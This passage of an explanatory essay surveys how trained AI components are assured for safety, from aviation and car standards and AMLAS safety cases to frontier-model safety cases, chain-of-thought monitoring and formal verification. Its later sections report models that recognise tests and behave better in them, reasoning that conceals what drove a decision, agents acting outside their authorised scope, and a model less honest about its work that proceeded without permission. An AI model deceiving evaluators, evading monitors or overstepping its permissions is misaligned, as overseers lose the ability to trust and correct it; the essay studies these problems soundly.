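Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing a joint standard to fill part of this gap. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December.

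The first edition covers only offline supervised learning. It would suit the traffic-warning network but not NASA's F-15 controller, which learned in flight. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

### A safety case for one component

Researchers at the University of York published a method in 2021 for arguing that a trained component is safe enough within a particular system. It is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and is free for any industry to use. It has six stages, and each produces part of a safety case together with its evidence:

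1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the safety requirement that the component has to support.
2. Turn that requirement into requirements the developers can measure on a network.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements inside the real system, and that the system can cope with its errors.

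A careless argument can go badly wrong at the second stage. Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the car has to react by the time they are 29 metres apart. At ten images a second, the car's network gets about seven chances to detect the person. If it misses 10% of pedestrians in each image, and the misses are independent, it will miss only one pedestrian in 10 million in all seven images.

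But the misses might not be independent. The network could miss one person in 20 every time, perhaps because of dark clothing, and everyone else in only 5% of images. Its average miss rate would still be about 10%, so a requirement of "at least 90% detected per image" would accept it as well as a network whose misses are independent. The engineers need to limit how many people the network misses in all seven images, and then test it on sequences instead of separate photographs.

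Markus Borg and colleagues later used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians with a neural network. They published the case with the software so others can check it. The brake worked only in a simulator and within a narrow operating domain. The case shows that a team can carry out all six stages, but not that an authority would accept the result for a car on the road.

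### Rules for cars

Carmakers already had two relevant safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. A network that misses a pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448, because the computer has run the network correctly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI with guidance on data, training and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before agreement on a full standard.

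UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 whose main author was Koopman, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. The company must present a safety case, which an independent assessor checks. The standard includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the company must address each one or explain why it can be ignored. It doesn't prescribe a technology, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, so two companies could comply with quite different evidence. It is voluntary unless a regulator or a customer requires it.

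In 2020, countries working through the United Nations adopted Regulation 157, which lets a car drive itself in its lane on a motorway. The regulation first applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Before granting legal approval, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads.

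The regulation also compares the car with a competent human driver. In its guidance for a vehicle cutting in ahead, that driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to about 7.6 m/s². If such a driver could avoid the collision, the car should too. This specifies how the car must behave on the road, without defining a pedestrian in pixels, and leaves the manufacturer to determine whether its camera network is good enough. However, the tests can cover only a small share of the situations the car will meet.

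The EU added rules for fully driverless vehicles in 2022, and UN bodies have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving. Both require tests, a safety case or similar file, audits of the company, and monitoring after release. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and states such as California decide who may run driverless services.

### What authorities have approved

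Winfield and Jirotka wrote in 2018 that existing safety-critical systems contain no AI. The record since then depends on the industry.

| System | Authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them | FDA, April 2018 | A trial with 900 patients at 10 clinics, in which it identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without |
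| Mercedes Drive Pilot, for slow traffic on motorways | German Federal Motor Transport Authority, December 2021 | Audits, documents and driving tests under UN Regulation 157 |
| Waymo's paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco | California Public Utilities Commission, August 2023, after a permit from the state's motor vehicle department | The company's safety plans, operating record and reports |
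| Daedalean's camera system for detecting other aircraft | None by October 2025; under review by EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Compliance with the requirements for level C |

The statement was already too broad in the year it appeared. The FDA had authorised IDx-DR, a screening test, and carmakers were selling emergency brakes whose cameras relied on trained networks. Winfield and Jirotka might reply that a screening test is less critical than an autopilot, because a later examination can usually find a missed case in time. Driverless taxis don't allow time to catch an error. But California only gave Waymo a permit to operate its taxis, and did not certify that the software meets a technical safety standard.

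The statement has held up much better for civil aircraft. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in October 2025 that no authority had certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. The nearest candidate was Daedalean's detector. AIN (2025) reported that the company was seeking approval for aeroplane and helicopter versions, both at the highest level EASA will initially accept. Nearly a year later, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described AI assistance for aircrew as "being explored".

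None of the three approvals in the table appears to have depended on an explanation of the system's individual decisions. The FDA accepted results from patients, and the transport authorities relied on tests, audits and operating records. This approach is closer to London's view of medical AI than to Winfield's.

### Does following the process make a system safe?

Engineers have long complained that a manufacturer can follow a standard without making its product safe. Littlewood and Strigini made this objection to aviation's software guidance in 1993. Ten years later, Andy German reported on an independent analysis of software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Programs developed to level A, the strictest, did not have noticeably fewer defects than those developed to level B, even though the additional work for level A was expensive.

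Safety cases can fail in the same way. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people writing it treated it as paperwork and assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. AMLAS and UL 4600 rely on safety cases, so they depend on someone being willing to look for reasons the system might be dangerous.

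Learning assurance has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on the list of conditions written at the start. The company with the traffic-warning network might list every weather, distance and sun angle, and the network might pass every test. But if nearly all the aircraft in its images are white, the network may have learned to look for white shapes and miss a dark green aircraft. Because paint colour wasn't on the list, nobody would have checked whether the data represented it, and the reviewers would find every document in order.

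EASA's process requires performance tests and monitoring in service as well as paperwork. But there is no operating record yet to show whether networks developed under learning assurance fail less often than others. German could compare finished programs from two levels of an established standard, but aviation has not yet certified a safety-critical network.

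## Does the argument hold for general-purpose AI agents?

The traffic-warning network performs one task, and its developers can list the conditions in which it will operate. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, because the same agent might repair a database and then book flights. Such an agent is a large language model with access to software tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code. A program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command.

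Winfield's worry about systems that learn still applies to general-purpose agents, even though developers usually freeze a model's weights between releases. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and any notes it has saved, so the agent can behave differently from week to week. The black box problem is also worse than in a car's camera network, because the largest language models are far bigger.

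### Work without an operating domain

Engineers could state in one formula what the emergency brake must do, but an agent's specification would be something like "do what the user wants without harming anyone", which is too vague to test against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what such a system can do only after training it, and that its behaviour varies with the wording of a request.

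Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent stays within its instructions in 99.9% of its steps, and the steps are independent, it has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of completing a 500-step task without overstepping, so it will overstep in about four out of ten such tasks. In practice, the risk may grow as the task goes on. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to do better. It also turned failures it had seen in use into new tests, and models that improved on those tests behaved more safely in use. This is a sensible way to explore a domain that nobody can describe in advance, but each of those tests was created only after a failure had occurred.

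The system may also change before anyone finishes assessing it. Lee and colleagues note that many companies build products on someone else's model, which the owner may update without telling them. Releases also come quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI already had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra less than a month after it came out.

### What developers claim in a safety case

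In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context. This is the difficult part for an agent, because its users choose the context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends safety cases to the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. A model that can use its developer's computers could do damage before any customer has access to it.

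Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four categories. Each has a different weakness.

| Argument | What the developers have to show | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Tests may understate its abilities, and the next model may be more able |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it | The model may find a way around them |
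| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but would not | It may behave differently when nobody is testing it |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe | Someone first has to establish that the advisers are trustworthy |

Lee and colleagues build their templates from claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim, for example, that a model cannot break into a well-defended company network by itself. The argument is that such an attack requires certain skills, which the developer's practice tasks test. The evidence is that the model failed all 50 tasks.

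If a model fails a task in all 50 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 6%, by the 3/n rule. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who let the model try ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker with better tools might also get better performance from the model than its testers did.

Inability is probably the easiest of the four arguments to make, but it stops working as models improve. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest on its scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer in that position has to rely on control or trustworthiness. Control requires guards like those that supervise a car's network, which can measure a simple quantity such as the distance to an obstacle. An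 agent's guard has no such quantity to measure. For example, a command that deletes 1,000 files could be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for.

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer. Lee and colleagues apply their method to a government system that evaluates tenders. If the system agrees with a panel of officials on 90% of bids, its decisions are similar to the panel's, but nobody certified the panel. Developers in this position often argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces, which is a weaker claim than saying it is safe.

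Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024 and said a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. It hoped a case would put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was "probably infeasible".

### Models that recognise tests

Calculating a system's safety from test results only works if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone programming it to, because tests often contain signs that they are tests, such as an implausible company name.

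Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without a violation. This would normally support a violation rate below one in 1,000. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative, and they support a rate below one in 100. The developers also need a reliable way to identify those 300. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which they must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

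Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. This looks like the explanation Winfield wanted for accident investigators. However, the text may leave out what led to the decision. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. Among the cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

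Developers now describe their models' written reasoning as less dependable for monitoring than it first seemed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, warns that this kind of monitoring is fragile and that changes in training could make it stop working. If a training program penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders should not see the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company measures, during training and again before release, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

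If a model wrote down its plans even moderately less often, a monitor could miss many more violations. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of violations when the model writes down what it is about to do, and 50% when the monitor can see only the actions. If the model writes down its plans nine times in ten, the monitor misses about 6% of violations. If the model does so only six times in ten, the monitor misses about 21%.

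### Safety documents before training

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside their authorised scope, which showed that their developers' assurance had fallen short. The most serious case was an attack on the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also added classifiers that check the values computed inside a model for each piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for whatever it covers.

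OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for "structured safety documentation" to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But the paper describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. The guidelines cover the reinforcement learning stage of training, not the use of the finished model.

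The procedure partly guards against the complacency that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case. According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, someone outside the training team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Each of the senior reviewers, who include the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.

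All these people work for OpenAI, which loses time and money if they say no. In November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such subversion. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

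There is some evidence that internal checks can stop a release. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, after tests showed that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and said that its new requirements were slowing its releases. This fits Winfield's expectation that more careful development would be slower, although OpenAI is still using neural networks.

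### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want stronger evidence than tests and monitoring can supply. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, described a family of methods with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the engineers are uncertain about.
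- A *safety specification* states which of the effects in that model are acceptable.
- A *verifier* supplies a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose a neural network controls the pump for a town's water tank. The tank holds 200 cubic metres, and the town must always have at least 20 in reserve. In the world model, the town uses between 10 and 30 cubic metres an hour, and nobody knows in advance how much it will be. If L is the level at the start of an hour, u the amount pumped and d the amount used, then

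next level = L + u − d

The network's proposed rule is to pump 30 cubic metres in any hour that starts with less than 120 in the tank, and otherwise none. The network also outputs a certificate, which is the claim that a level between 90 and 140 will always stay in that range. A checker needs to consider only two cases. Below 120, the level stays the same or rises by up to 20, so it ends between 90 and 140. From 120 to 140, it falls by between 10 and 30, so it ends between 90 and 130. If the tank starts with 100 cubic metres, it will therefore never run low or overflow.

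The proof holds even if the network found this rule by luck or has learned to deceive people, because the checker accepts the rule only if the two calculations work. Finding a certificate can take enormous effort, but engineers have to trust only the program that checks it, as with AlphaProof's proofs. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann hopes that networks will learn to find certificates for systems too complicated to analyse by hand, such as a power grid controlled by another network. Some of these certificates would be related to the energy-like quantity that NASA's engineers used for the F-15.

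People still have to check the specification and the assumptions. They have to confirm that the town never uses more than 30 cubic metres an hour and that a reserve of 20 cubic metres is enough. A specification may also have to state how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann wants the people affected to have a say in that. The method suits the pump because the task is narrow. It could cover one of a general-purpose agent's jobs, but specifying everything the agent may be asked to do would still be difficult.

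### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs will not give strong guarantees about the harms people fear most. A proof is about a symbolic model of the world, so it applies to the world only as well as the model does. For many threats, no adequate model exists. To prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce a dangerous virus, for example, engineers would need to predict how any sequence it could make would affect a human body. They would also need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and someone would have to inspect the machine to confirm that it matched the one described in the proof.

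Like the warehouse robot's proof, the water tank's protects nobody if an assumption is false. If a pipe bursts and 60 cubic metres an hour drain away, the level drops from 100 to 70, then 40, then 10. More generally, if a proof limits the probability of harm to ε whenever the model is right, the engineers can claim only that

probability of harm ≤ ε + probability that the model is wrong

A proof that ε is at most one in a million is worth little if there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important.

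Supporters of the approach reply that a model can be useful without being exact. The tank's model doesn't predict how much water the town will use, but the proof covers every pattern of use within the range. Engineers can widen the range, but they would then need a bigger tank or a more cautious rule. Ammann also wants monitors that compare what happens with what the model allows. According to the tank's model, the level cannot fall below 100 in the first hour, so a reading of 70 in that hour would mean something is wrong, and there would still be more than an hour and a half to close a valve.

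These replies work well for pumps and other machines that engineers already model successfully. They are much weaker for an agent that sends emails, because the harm depends on what readers do next, and nobody has equations that usefully bound what readers do. Dickson's point about inspection also stands. Anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them, and Ammann lists this among the open problems.

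### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, is spending £59 million to develop these ideas. It originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The aim was to provide the kind of quantitative guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

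The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models could soon do much of the work. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

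It then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. Earlier projects continued, including one whose team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains to model those chains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. The original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

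Software is an easier place to start than physical systems because the code itself supplies much of the world model, though ARIA did not say that physical modelling had failed. There is also a precedent in a US military research programme, where verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was labour, as the proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of code took about 11 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce that labour.

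In September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they verify. The programme is due to end in late 2027. It has so far produced no guarantee for a general-purpose agent, and its present goals don't require one.

### Components with clear meanings

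Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has a more ambitious proposal, closer to Winfield's. He wants developers to build advanced AI from components with precisely defined meanings, combined so that the meaning of the whole is equally clear. His *Make AI safe or make safe AI?* (2024) contrasts trying to make a system safe after building it with designing one to be safe from the start.

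One of Russell's projects illustrates the kind of component he has in mind. In 2010, Nimar Arora, Russell and colleagues described a program that detects earthquakes and nuclear tests. It contains separate models of how often such events happen, how their waves travel through the Earth and how likely each monitoring station is to detect them. The program works out which events would best explain the signals from all the stations. A seismologist can inspect or correct each model separately. The program outperformed the existing software and found some events that human analysts had missed.

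Seismologists could write these models because they understand how waves travel. Nobody has comparable equations for the meaning of a contract or the cause of a software bug, and this is the main reason most developers have not followed Russell. Language models learned to handle both from examples, and they kept improving as developers added data and computing power. A company that stopped to look for such equations would risk falling years behind its competitors and might never find them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* accepts the use of large models and recommends limiting formal proof to the parts of a system where engineers can define correct behaviour.

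Russell also co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI, an approach that would let developers keep opaque networks as long as a checker approved what the networks proposed.
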